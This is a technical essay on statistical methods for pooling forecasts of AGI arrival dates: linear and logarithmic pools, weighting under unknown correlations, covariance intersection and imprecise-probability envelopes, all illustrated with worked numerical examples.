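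*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. The earlier coin example, in which two forecasters see separate flips, shows why. If both flips land heads, each forecaster says 2/3, but the right answer is 3/4. If both land tails, each says 1/3, but the right answer is 1/4. Each forecaster is calibrated, but their average is too close to 50% in both cases.

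Now suppose there is some chance that they watched the same flip, and the pooler doesn't know whether they did.

| Chance that they watched the same flip | Average when both say 2/3 | How often heads then comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

So the calibration error is small when redundancy is high, which is the main reply to the theorem.

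*Combining Predictive Distributions* extends the theorem to whole distributions. If a forecaster is calibrated, the true date is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their distribution. The linear pool averages the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date, so the true date's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in their distributions. Unless those percentiles always match, their average tends to be closer to 50 than a single forecaster's percentile, just as the average of two dice tends to be closer to 3.5 than a single die. The true date therefore falls in the pool's tails too rarely, which means the pool is too wide.

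The size of this effect follows from the variance of an average. For m equally weighted, calibrated forecasters whose percentiles have correlation ρ, the variance of the pool's percentile is this fraction of what it should be:

1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ

For three forecasters the fraction is 67% if the correlation is 0.5 and 93% if it is 0.9.

The extra width is useful when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *Combining Predictive Distributions* gives this as a reason why the linear pool does well in practice, since real forecasts are often overconfident. But the amount of widening depends on how much the forecasters disagree, so it may be more or less than is needed to correct their overconfidence, and if three overconfident forecasters agree, the pool doesn't widen their forecasts at all.

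Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the pooled cumulative probability through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting both of the curve's parameters to 1 changes nothing, while setting both to 2 sharpens the pool, moving 60% to 65% and 20% to 10%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of when an event will occur, and estimates the parameters from training data. For AGI, a pooler would have to choose the parameters by judgement, and the right choice depends on how redundant the forecasts are, which is unknown.

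### What a rule that stays in the middle wastes

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two doctors who examine the same patient. One looks only at an MRI scan and the other only at a blood test. Neither finds anything wrong, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Every kind of average gives 90%, but anyone who saw both results would be more confident. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy and consider it a drawback of linear averaging that the result can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast.

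Whether to raise or lower the average again depends on the starting probability. If the tests are conditionally independent, the combined probability that the patient is healthy is 99% when half of such patients are healthy, but only 81% when 95% are healthy, because each doctor's 90% is then below the starting probability and so is weak evidence of illness.

Satopää proves that averaging rules in general waste information. He calls a rule efficient if, for at least one information structure, it uses everything the forecasts reveal. If forecasters are calibrated and each has a finite amount of information, a rule can't be efficient if its result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. This applies to the linear pool, the geometric mean of odds, and averages that drop the highest and lowest forecasts.

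A pooling rule can't be efficient if it always lands strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when calibrated forecasters disagree. Suppose 80% is the highest probability that any of them ever gives. When forecaster A says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, so an efficient pool must average 80% on those occasions. But this rule never exceeds 80%, and it falls below 80% whenever someone disagrees with A. It can average 80% only if nobody ever disagrees with A on those occasions. The same argument applies to the next highest probability, and so on until no disagreement is left.

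Satopää shows that an average counts shared evidence exactly once, not too many times as critics often say, and counts private evidence too little. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2045 before seeing any evidence. Shared evidence moves both forecasts 6 years earlier. Private evidence moves the first forecast another 3 years earlier and the second 1 year later, so they report 2036 and 2040, and the average is 2038. If the effects add up, someone with all the evidence would say 2037. The average includes the full 6 years of shared evidence but only half of each private adjustment.

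The pooler can't separate the shared part of a forecast from the private part, so giving more weight to private evidence also gives more weight to shared evidence. Satopää shows that this makes some double counting worth accepting. If the shared evidence matters as much as each forecaster's private evidence, the best fixed rule adds two thirds of each forecaster's update to the starting date. The shared evidence is in both updates, so it gets 4/3 of its full weight, while each private piece gets 2/3.

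This loss also shrinks as redundancy rises, but it depends on the number of forecasters too. Suppose shared evidence accounts for 90% of the variance of each forecast, and the private pieces of evidence are independent of one another. With two forecasters, averaging achieves 95% of an ideal forecaster's improvement over the starting value. With twenty, it achieves only 38%, because the twenty small private pieces together outweigh the shared part. Heavy overlap between any two forecasters is therefore a good reason to average a small panel, but a weaker one for a large crowd, unless the private pieces overlap as well.

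### "They share everything, so average"

People often defend averaging AGI forecasts by saying that the forecasters all have the same evidence. But Bayesians with the same evidence and the same starting probability would agree, so forecasters who disagree must have some private evidence, different starting probabilities, or errors in how they judged the evidence. Averaging loses information when forecasters have private evidence, so the defence has to rest on different starting probabilities or errors of judgment.

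Suppose two forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 20% and 60%, then see the same evidence, which is four times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. They move to 50% and 86%. The logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of their odds, gives 71%. Pooling their starting odds and then applying the evidence once also gives 71%. So the logarithmic pool counts the shared evidence exactly once while compromising between the two starting points. With the linear pool, averaging the final forecasts gives 68%, but averaging the starting probabilities and then updating gives 73%.

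*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an inconsistency in the logarithmic pool alongside a different one in the linear pool. The logarithmic pool's forecast for a long period can change when the pooler divides that period into shorter ones.

| | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 40% | 50% |
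| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% |

Both forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but the logarithmic pool of their whole distributions gives 44%. Applying the same rule only to the yes/no question of whether AGI arrives by then would give 50%. No formula avoids both inconsistencies, except by following a single forecaster. Anyone using the logarithmic pool for dates should therefore say whether they pooled whole distributions or one deadline at a time.

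The case for averaging is strongest when forecasts differ because of errors of judgement. Satopää cites a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. They had all looked at the same animal, and their misjudgements largely cancelled out, so the average guess was 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. In a model with both misjudgements and private evidence, Satopää finds that averaging the forecasts of a large crowd removes the misjudgements but still loses private evidence.

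If the three date forecasters share all their evidence and differ only through independent misjudgements, the gaps between their means show roughly how large those misjudgements are. The misjudgements have an estimated variance of 42/2 = 21, so the average of three has an error variance of about 7. Adding the variance of 25 that each forecaster reports gives 32, or a standard deviation of 5.7 years. The linear pool's 6.2 is slightly too wide, and the 5 given by the other two averages is slightly too narrow. If the forecasters misjudge in the same direction, the gaps between their means don't reflect that shared error, and all three pools are too narrow.

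AGI forecasters who have read the same papers can still differ by decades. Private facts are unlikely to explain gaps that large, so most of the disagreement probably comes from different starting points and readings of the evidence. That favours some form of averaging, but the forecasters may still have some private evidence, and averaging could lose part of it.

### When does averaging agree with Bayesian updating?

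Koliander and colleagues point out that Bayesian pooling generally requires knowing the forecasters' starting probabilities and the dependence between them. Averaging requires neither, but it matches the Bayesian answer only in special cases.

A weighted average can pool forecasts correctly when one forecaster has seen everything the others have and gets all the weight. Fixed positive weights on several forecasters give the wrong answer when one of them learns the outcome and the others don't. If one forecaster has proof that AGI won't arrive by 2030 and says 0%, the pooled forecast should also be 0%, but an equal average will be higher unless the others say 0% too.

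One philosopher made the stronger claim that linear averaging agrees with Bayesian updating only if the experts always give the same forecast. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates the philosopher's main result. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem doesn't depend on that argument. A correct Bayesian forecast is calibrated, but an average of distinct calibrated forecasts, with positive weights that sum to one, is not, so the average can't always match the Bayesian forecast.

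They can match if the weights may sum to more than one. Neyman describes a generalised linear pool, which adds up the forecasters' weighted moves away from a known starting value p₀:

p = p₀ + w₁(p₁ − p₀) + … + wₘ(pₘ − p₀)

When each forecaster sees a separate flip of the coin, a weight of 3/4 on each forecaster gives 75% after two heads, 50% after one head and one tail, and 25% after two tails, all exactly right. The formula is also exact when the quantity to forecast is a sum of independent, normally distributed pieces of evidence and each forecaster sees some of them.

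Neyman proves a similar result for the logarithmic pool, using signals that are normally distributed around one value if the event will happen and around its opposite if it won't. If m forecasters are equally reliable and their signals have correlation ρ given the outcome, the weight on each forecaster's update in log-odds works out as

w = 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, this gives the independence rule. As the correlation approaches 1, it approaches the ordinary logarithmic pool and the forecasts become identical, so in this model averaging is exactly right only when the forecasts all agree.

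### One extreme forecaster

Suppose the third date forecaster's mean is 2080 instead of 2041, still with a standard deviation of 5 years. The linear pool then has two clusters, with two thirds of the probability in or near the 2030s and one third around 2080. Its median moves only from 2036 to 2037, but its standard deviation rises to 22.5 years. The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging both give a normal distribution centred on 2049, with a standard deviation of 5 years. They put 80% of the probability between about 2043 and 2055, though none of the three forecasters gives that range more than 7%.

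If the forecaster at 2080 is much less sure, with a standard deviation of 20 years, the logarithmic pool's centre moves back to 2035. The quantile average's centre doesn't depend on how confident each forecaster is, so it stays at 2049.

The logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to low probabilities. In Neyman's example of where this helps, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible.

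But a low probability may also reflect overconfidence. If nine forecasters give AGI a 20% chance of arriving after 2060 and a tenth gives it 0.001%, the linear pool gives 18% and the geometric mean of odds gives 8%. If the tenth forecaster gives exactly 0%, the logarithmic pool is also 0%, however many people disagree. In a linear pool, a forecaster with a tenth of the weight can lower the others' average probability by at most a tenth of its value.

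The pooling methods differ most in the chance they give that AGI never arrives. Suppose three forecasters put that chance at 20%, 5% and 0%. The linear pool gives 8%. The logarithmic pool gives 0%, because one forecaster has ruled it out. Quantile averaging gives 20%, because the first forecaster has no date for any cumulative probability above 80%, and an average that includes "never" is also "never". A pooler can avoid the last two results by averaging the chance that AGI arrives at all, then pooling the forecasters' dates on the assumption that it does.

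## How should weights be set when correlations cannot be estimated?

The averages discussed so far mostly used equal weights. A pooler who knew the typical size of each forecaster's errors and how strongly those errors are correlated could do better, sometimes with very unequal weights. But the best weights are very sensitive to the correlation, which nobody can estimate for AGI. A cautious pooler therefore chooses the weights whose worst possible result is least bad. That means following the forecaster who claims the most precision if the pooler trusts such claims, and often means equal weights otherwise.

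### The correlated-error model

Suppose each forecaster reports a date equal to the true date plus an error. The errors average zero, forecaster i's error has standard deviation σᵢ, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The model covers forecasts that assume AGI arrives. Koliander and colleagues note that most early work on Bayesian pooling used this model with normally distributed errors.

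With weight w on one forecaster and 1 − w on another, the variance of the pooled error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the minimum-variance weight:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose forecaster D says 2034 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and forecaster E says 2042 with a standard deviation of 8. D's weight is then (64 − 32ρ)/(80 − 64ρ).

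| Correlation | Weight on D | Weight on E | Pooled date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2035.6 | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2034.0 | 4.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2031.3 | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 2029.4 | 2.9 years |

Above a correlation of 0.5, E's weight is negative and the pooled date is earlier than both forecasts. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumptions. With a correlation of 0.8, whenever D is one year too late, E is on average 1.6 years too late. E's later date therefore suggests that both forecasts are too late. The 8-year gap between them implies that D is 2.7 years too late, a third of the gap.

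A pooled date of 2031 from forecasts of 2034 and 2042 depends so heavily on the correlation that most people would rightly hesitate to publish it. Even with thirty past errors from each forecaster and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.62 to 0.90. As the correlation rises across that range, the pooled date moves from 2033 to 2029.

A negative weight for E also requires E to react more strongly than D to whatever misleads them both, perhaps by extrapolating the same faulty trend much further. If each error is instead the sum of a part that both forecasters share and an unrelated part of their own, the shared part's variance can't exceed D's 16. The correlation is then at most 16/(4 × 8) = 0.5, so E's weight is never below zero.

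Some positive correlation is likely even between forecasters who have never read the same paper. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024), a review of how engineers combine uncertain estimates, explains that when two sensors track the same object, an unexpected change in its motion makes both predictions wrong in the same way, even if their earlier errors were unrelated. A war or a collapse in investment would likewise make AGI forecasts wrong in the same way. If each forecaster's error has a variance of 25, of which 16 comes from such events, the correlation is 0.64 even if the rest of their errors are independent.

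Adding forecasters then helps much less than one might expect. If m equally precise forecasters all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### Minimax weights

The table shows the true standard deviation of the pooled error for four choices of weight on D.

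| Weight on D | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Worst case over all correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.33 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

If any correlation is possible, the minimax choice is to give D all the weight and ignore E. When D's weight w is between 0 and 1, the worst correlation is 1, and the pooled standard deviation is 4w + 8(1 − w), which falls as w rises. When w is above 1, the worst correlation is −1, and the standard deviation rises with w. This matches the result for yes/no decisions, where following the best single source gave the best guarantee.

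Narrowing the range of possible correlations can change the weights. If the pooler is sure that the correlation is between 0 and 0.3, the worst case is 0.3, and the minimax weight on D is 0.89. If the upper limit is 0.5 or more, D again gets all the weight, unless the pooler can also rule out low correlations. In that case, the minimax weight on E is negative. For example, if the correlation is known to be at least 0.7, the minimax weights are 1.18 on D and −0.18 on E, but they lower the worst standard deviation only from 4 years to 3.85.

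If the forecasters are equally precise, equal weights are minimax under any upper limit r on the correlations, provided that none is negative. When every pair has correlation r, the pooled variance is

σ²[r + (1 − r)(w₁² + … + wₘ²)]

which is lowest when the weights are equal, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. No other set of weights can therefore do better in this case. With equal weights, lowering any correlation only reduces the variance, so this case is also their worst. The pooler doesn't need to know r to choose the weights, though it does affect how uncertain the result is. For three forecasters with a standard deviation of 5 years, the pooled figure is at most 4.1 years if r is 0.5 and 4.8 if r is 0.9.

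A pooler who has beliefs about the correlation, rather than just limits on it, can set the weights using the average correlation they expect. This works because, for any fixed weights, the pooled variance is linear in ρ, so its expected value depends only on that average. For D and E, someone who thinks all correlations between 0 and 1 are equally likely should use the weight for 0.5, which gives D everything. Someone who thinks all correlations between −1 and 1 are equally likely should use the weight for 0, which gives D 0.8.

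### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists often have enough past forecast errors to estimate weights, yet equal weights are often more accurate than the estimated "optimal" ones. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Equal weights often beat estimated weights in practice, which Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute to error in estimating the weights. Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 5 and 6 years and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the more precise forecaster is 0.68, which gives a pooled variance of 21.8. Equal weights give 22.8, so knowing the best weights would reduce the variance by only about 4%. Estimating the weight from T past errors per forecaster raises the expected variance by a fraction of about 1/(T − 2), if the errors are normal and independent over time. The pooler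 therefore needs about 25 past errors from each forecaster before the estimated weight can be expected to beat equal weights.

More forecasters make this worse. With m forecasters, there are m − 1 weights to estimate, and the fraction becomes (m − 1)/(T − m). For ten forecasters and forty past errors, it is 30%, which is far more than the likely gain unless some forecasters are much better than others.

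Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore correlations and estimate weights from the variances alone. In the example, ignoring the real correlation lowers the more precise forecaster's weight from 0.68 to 0.59 and raises the variance by about 1%, from 21.8 to 22.0. Even a modest error in estimating the correlation could raise the variance by more.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual proof of optimality treats the weights as fixed, but in practice they are estimated and therefore random. Combining unbiased forecasts with random weights can produce a biased forecast, because the errors in the weights may be related to the errors in the forecasts. The combined forecast also has a higher variance than the proof implies, and may be less accurate than an equally weighted average or even the original forecasts.

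Another explanation is that relationships between forecasters change over time, so weights fitted to the past don't suit the future. This would apply strongly to AGI forecasts if a pooler borrowed correlations from short-range questions about benchmarks. The puzzle suggests that a pooler loses little by lacking estimated weights if the forecasters are about equally good, but it is much weaker evidence when a few forecasters are far better than the rest.

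### Covariance intersection

Engineers face a similar problem when vehicles or robots exchange estimates of an object's position. Each vehicle combines the estimates it receives with its own data and passes on the result, so data soon returns to the vehicle that collected it, and nobody can track which estimates share data. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck exchange estimates as they track a van approaching a junction. Treating these estimates as independent makes the combined estimate of the van's path overconfident, so new measurements get too little weight and the estimate overshoots when the van turns. An overconfident pool of AGI forecasts would be similarly slow to respond to new evidence.

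In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann proposed a rule called covariance intersection to prevent this. For two forecasts of a date, x₁ and x₂, with stated variances V₁ and V₂, the pooled variance V and date x are

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V[ωx₁/V₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/V₂]

where ω is between 0 and 1. For normal distributions this is the logarithmic pool. What Julier and Uhlmann added was a guarantee, and a way to choose ω, which is to make the pooled variance (or a similar measure) as small as possible.

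If neither forecaster understates their expected squared error, the pooled variance is guaranteed not to understate the pooled forecast's expected squared error, whatever the correlation. Forsling and colleagues prove this by inflating the variances. Dividing V₁ by ω and V₂ by 1 − ω makes them large enough to cover any possible correlation, so the pooler can safely combine the forecasts as if they were independent. With ω at one half, D's variance rises from 16 to 32 and E's from 64 to 128. Combining the forecasts with these variances gives a date of 2035.6 and a variance of 25.6, or a standard deviation of 5.1 years. The independence rule with a flat prior gives the same date but a standard deviation of only 3.6 years.

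For a single date there is also a short direct proof. If the stated variances are correct, the worst case is a correlation of 1, where the pooled error has a standard deviation of V[ω/σ₁ + (1 − ω)/σ₂]. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the variance is at most V²[ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²]. The part in brackets is 1/V, so this bound equals V. In the example, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 years, below the rule's 5.1.

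### Why it picks one forecaster

For a single date, choosing ω to minimise the pooled variance has the awkward result of discarding the less certain forecast. 1/V is a weighted average of 1/16 and 1/64, so V is smallest when all the weight is on 1/16. Covariance intersection therefore returns D's forecast unchanged. Forsling and colleagues show the same thing with variances of 1 and 4, and remark that no fusion takes place.

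The rule's caution is justified here. In *Analysis of Set-theoretic and Stochastic Models for Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues calculate the pooled variance for a pooler who knows the correlation and uses the best weights. It is at most the smaller of the two original variances, and for D and E it reaches that maximum at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation E's forecast adds nothing to D's, so a pooler who can't rule it out can't guarantee any improvement. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, also by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates, though not necessarily for three or more. For a single date, following the most precise forecaster remains minimax however many forecasters there are, because if all the errors are perfectly correlated,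 the pooled standard deviation is a weighted average of the individual ones.

Following one forecaster also makes the pooled date unstable. If E's stated standard deviation fell from 8 years to 3.9, the pooled date would jump from 2034 to 2042. It would return to 2034 if D's then fell to 3.8.

Reinhardt and colleagues object that the rule favors one source with a small variance, which may be an outlier, over many sources with larger variances. They suggest treating every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely and averaging the resulting forecasts, which gives D a weight of 0.91. That average has no guarantee, so they use it only to choose ω and then apply covariance intersection. For D and E, giving E some influence raises the reported standard deviation from 4 to 4.5 years.

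Covariance intersection does combine forecasts when each covers several quantities and the forecasters are good at different ones. Suppose the date of AGI depends on the sum of two delays, one for hardware and one for algorithms. Forecaster D's standard deviation is 1 year for hardware and 2 for algorithms, and forecaster E's is the reverse. If each forecaster's two errors are uncorrelated, either forecast alone has a total variance of 1 + 4 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 years. Covariance intersection with ω at one half gives each delay a variance of 1.6, for a total of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.8 years, whatever the correlations between D and E. This is a good reason to ask AGI forecasters for the parts of their forecasts as well as a final date.

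### What partial knowledge adds

Forsling and colleagues say that covariance intersection is often too cautious in practice, because the extreme correlations it allows for seldom occur. In 1,000 simulated runs of the junction scene, covariance intersection overstated the error, while treating the estimates as independent seriously understated it during the turn. The result depended on how often the vehicles communicated. Even assuming independence might be adequate if they rarely did, but AGI forecasters communicate all the time.

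One way to be less cautious is to assume a particular form of dependence. Noack, Sijs and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, suppose that each estimate combines some private information with one piece of information that both share, and that these pieces have unrelated errors. Precisions (one divided by the variance) then add up, so combining the forecasts as if they were independent counts the shared precision twice. If the pooler knew the shared piece, they could subtract it once. Inverse covariance intersection instead subtracts an upper limit on what could be shared:

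1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂ − 1/(ωV₁ + (1 − ω)V₂)

In *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck show that the rule can remain safe when the estimates contain correlated information instead of an identical piece. For estimates of several quantities, it usually gives a smaller variance than covariance intersection. For a single date, however, the ω that minimises the variance again leaves D's forecast unchanged, because D might already have all of E's information.

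The assumption is still useful if the pooler can estimate how much of E's evidence D has already seen. If a share s of E's precision comes from information that D also has, the correlation between their errors is s × 4/8, or half of s. If s is 0.5, the correlation is 0.25, D's weight is 0.875 and the pooled standard deviation is 3.9 years. A pooler may find it easier to judge this share than to judge a correlation directly.

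Another variant, split covariance intersection, inflates only the part of each error whose correlation is unknown. Suppose two forecasters each have a variance of 25, of which 9 comes from independent misjudgements. With equal weights, each inflated variance is 9 + 16/0.5 = 41. Combining the forecasts gives a variance of 20.5, or a standard deviation of 4.5 years instead of 5. This improvement depends entirely on the misjudgements being independent. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes the theory for completely unknown correlations as mature, but says various cases of partial knowledge are still being actively researched.

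### From dates to whole distributions

AGI forecasts have long tails, so a mean and a variance leave out a lot. The natural extension of covariance intersection is the logarithmic pool of the whole distributions, with weights ω and 1 − ω. Like the original rule, it counts shared evidence once and returns identical forecasts unchanged. In *Nonlinear Decentralized Data Fusion with Generalized Inverse Covariance Intersection*, Noack, Orguner and Hanebeck extend inverse covariance intersection to whole distributions, but their rule can change identical forecasts. When they pooled two identical two-peaked distributions, the result was more confident than either. That would be a serious fault for AGI forecasts, because a forecaster may expect AGI either within a few years or after a long delay, and others may copy the forecast.

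Forsling and colleagues warn against the common belief that the guarantee also holds for the logarithmic pool of whole distributions. An estimate of a mean and variance is cautious if it doesn't understate the expected squared error, but there is no agreed equivalent for whole distributions. Bailey, Julier and Agamennoni proposed one in 2012, based on entropy (how spread out a distribution is) and on preserving the order of values from most to least likely, and researchers have since suggested others. A pooler therefore can't promise that the logarithmic pool's 80% range is cautious enough under every kind of dependence.

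The alternative is the linear pool, the arithmetic average of the densities. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) ranks the variances that several rules produce from the same forecasts and weights. These are the results for D and E with all weights fixed at one half.

| Rule | Pooled date | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence rule, flat prior | 2035.6 | 3.6 years |
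| Inverse covariance intersection | 2034.5 | 4.3 years |
| Covariance intersection | 2035.6 | 5.1 years |
| Linear pool | 2038.0 | 7.5 years |
| Covariance union | 2038.0 | 8.9 years |

Covariance union allows more for the forecasters' disagreement than the linear pool does. It adds each forecaster's stated variance to the squared distance between their date and the pooled date, then reports the largest sum. Here the largest is E's, 64 + 4² = 80. Li and colleagues explain that the result is safe as long as at least one forecaster is honest about their variance, though the proof assumes that this forecaster's error is unrelated to the pooled date.

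### The reward for claiming precision

Apart from covariance union, the guarantees above require every forecaster to state an honest variance. This requirement is the main difficulty in using them for AGI. An engineer can measure a sensor's errors over thousands of tests, but an AGI forecaster's standard deviation expresses only how confident they are, and nobody has a record to check it against.

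Suppose E's errors have a standard deviation of 8 years, but E claims 2. Covariance intersection now returns E's date of 2042 with a standard deviation of 2 years, a quarter of the correct figure. Inverse-variance weights, which are optimal for independent errors, also fail because they give E 80% of the weight. Covariance union reports 2038 with a standard deviation of 5.7 years, but this result relies on D's honesty.

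This can happen even when every forecaster is honest. For example, ten forecasters might all have errors with a standard deviation of 6 years, but misjudge their own accuracy and state figures spread evenly from 4 to 8. A rule that follows the forecaster with the smallest stated standard deviation would pick the one who says 4, so the result would be overconfident. It would also be less accurate than a simple average. If the correlations are 0.5, the average of the ten has a standard deviation of 4.4 years, compared with 6 for the chosen forecaster. A larger panel makes the problem worse, because it's more likely to include someone extremely overconfident.

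Forsling and colleagues mention a variant that lets the weights sum to less than one, in case an estimate's stated error is too small. If the weights sum to one half, for example, the pooled variance doubles. But if the pooler still chooses the weights that minimise the stated variance, the pooled date is still the most confident forecaster's.

It is safer to ignore stated precision when setting weights. Suppose the pooler believes that one of m forecasters has a standard deviation of 8 years and the rest have 4, but doesn't know which one. With positive weights, the worst case is that all the errors are perfectly correlated and the least accurate forecaster has the largest weight. The pooled standard deviation is then 4 years plus the largest weight times 4 years, which is lowest when the weights are equal. For two forecasters, the worst case is 6 years with equal weights and 8 years with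 all the weight on one. For five, it is 4.8 years with equal weights.

This is a stronger argument for equal weights on AGI forecasts than the forecast combination puzzle, because it doesn't depend on experience in economics. But it applies only when the pooler has no information about which forecasters are better. If a forecaster has a good record on related questions, or clearly hasn't thought about the subject, the pooler has a reason to use unequal weights, whatever confidence anyone states.

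### Weighting by groups

If several forecasters repeat the same analysis, weighting everyone equally counts that analysis several times. A partial remedy is to group forecasters who plainly share sources, pool the forecasts within each group, and then weight the groups equally.

Suppose four people co-wrote a timelines report and a fifth worked separately. Each person's forecast error has a standard deviation of 5 years. The fifth person's error has a correlation of 0.3 with each co-author's, and the co-authors' errors have a correlation of either 0.9 or 0.3 with one another.

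| Weights | Co-authors' correlation is 0.9 | Co-authors' correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth for each person | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Half for the co-authors, half for the fifth person | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |

If the co-authors' correlation is 0.9, the best weight for them as a group is 0.53, so giving them half is almost ideal. If it is only 0.3, grouping them wastes some of their separate evidence. Grouping people who overlap little and separating people who overlap strongly reduce accuracy by about the same amount, so people should be grouped when strong overlap is about as likely as not. This requires only a rough judgement of overlap, not an estimate of each correlation.

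A compromise is to weight each group by the number of independent forecasters it is equivalent to, using the earlier formula. Four co-authors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. If the groups are independent, the co-authors should together get 1.6 votes to the fifth person's one, or 62% of the weight.

Grouping assumes that the groups are about equally reliable. If the fifth person's standard deviation were 10 years instead of 5, and the co-authors' correlation were 0.9, giving that person half the weight would raise the pooled figure to 6.2 years, compared with 4.9 if everyone had equal weight. Grouping also gives a lone eccentric as much extra weight as a lone expert, and a team could gain weight by presenting its members as separate groups.

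Grouping also assumes clear boundaries between groups. The November 2026 timelines update has co-authors who form an obvious group, but other forecasters have also read the METR report that influenced those co-authors most. A group of everyone who has used that report may include most of the field, while grouping only the co-authors leaves groups that still share evidence. Grouping helps when overlap is much stronger within groups than between them, so co-authorship and open copying are better reasons to group people than a shared reading list. If everyone shares the same sources to the same degree, grouping gives the pooler no reason to depart from equal weights.

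## When is a set of distributions a better answer than a single one?

A pooler who can't defend any weights can report a set of distributions instead of a single one. The set shows how far the forecasters disagree, which an average hides. A set works best when the forecasters interpret the same evidence differently. If they have separate evidence, the correct forecast may lie outside the set, so reporting a set doesn't solve the problem of unknown dependence.

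### Lower and upper probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. The first preference implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability for blue can justify both.

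Theories of imprecise probability represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of distributions. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. A, B and C gave AGI by the end of 2035 a 50%, 60% and 70% chance, so with their forecasts as the set, its lower probability is 50% and its upper probability is 70%. The chance that AGI does not arrive by then ranges from 30% to 50%.

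The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. Someone with a lower probability of 50% and an upper probability of 70% would buy it for up to 50 cents or sell it for 70 cents or more, but would not trade at prices in between. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) points out that a group using these prices never makes a trade that one of its members expects to lose money on. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* likewise calls it prudent to pool experts' valuations by adopting the lowest.

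### Two ways to build an envelope

One way to build the set is to include every weighted average, or linear pool, of the forecast distributions. This set is called their convex hull, and it contains each original forecast.

The other way is to plot each forecaster's cumulative probability of AGI against the date, then keep the highest and lowest values at each date. These two curves form a probability box, which contains every distribution whose cumulative curve stays between them. Here are some values for the three date forecasters from earlier, whose distributions had means of 2032, 2035 and 2041 and standard deviations of 5 years.

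| Date | Lowest chance that AGI has arrived | Highest chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 34% |
| 2035 | 12% | 73% |
| 2040 | 42% | 95% |
| 2045 | 79% | over 99% |

The upper curve reaches 50% in 2032 and the lower curve in 2041, so the median date is between those years. If one forecaster gave AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving, the lower curve would never reach 50%, and the range for the median would have no upper limit.

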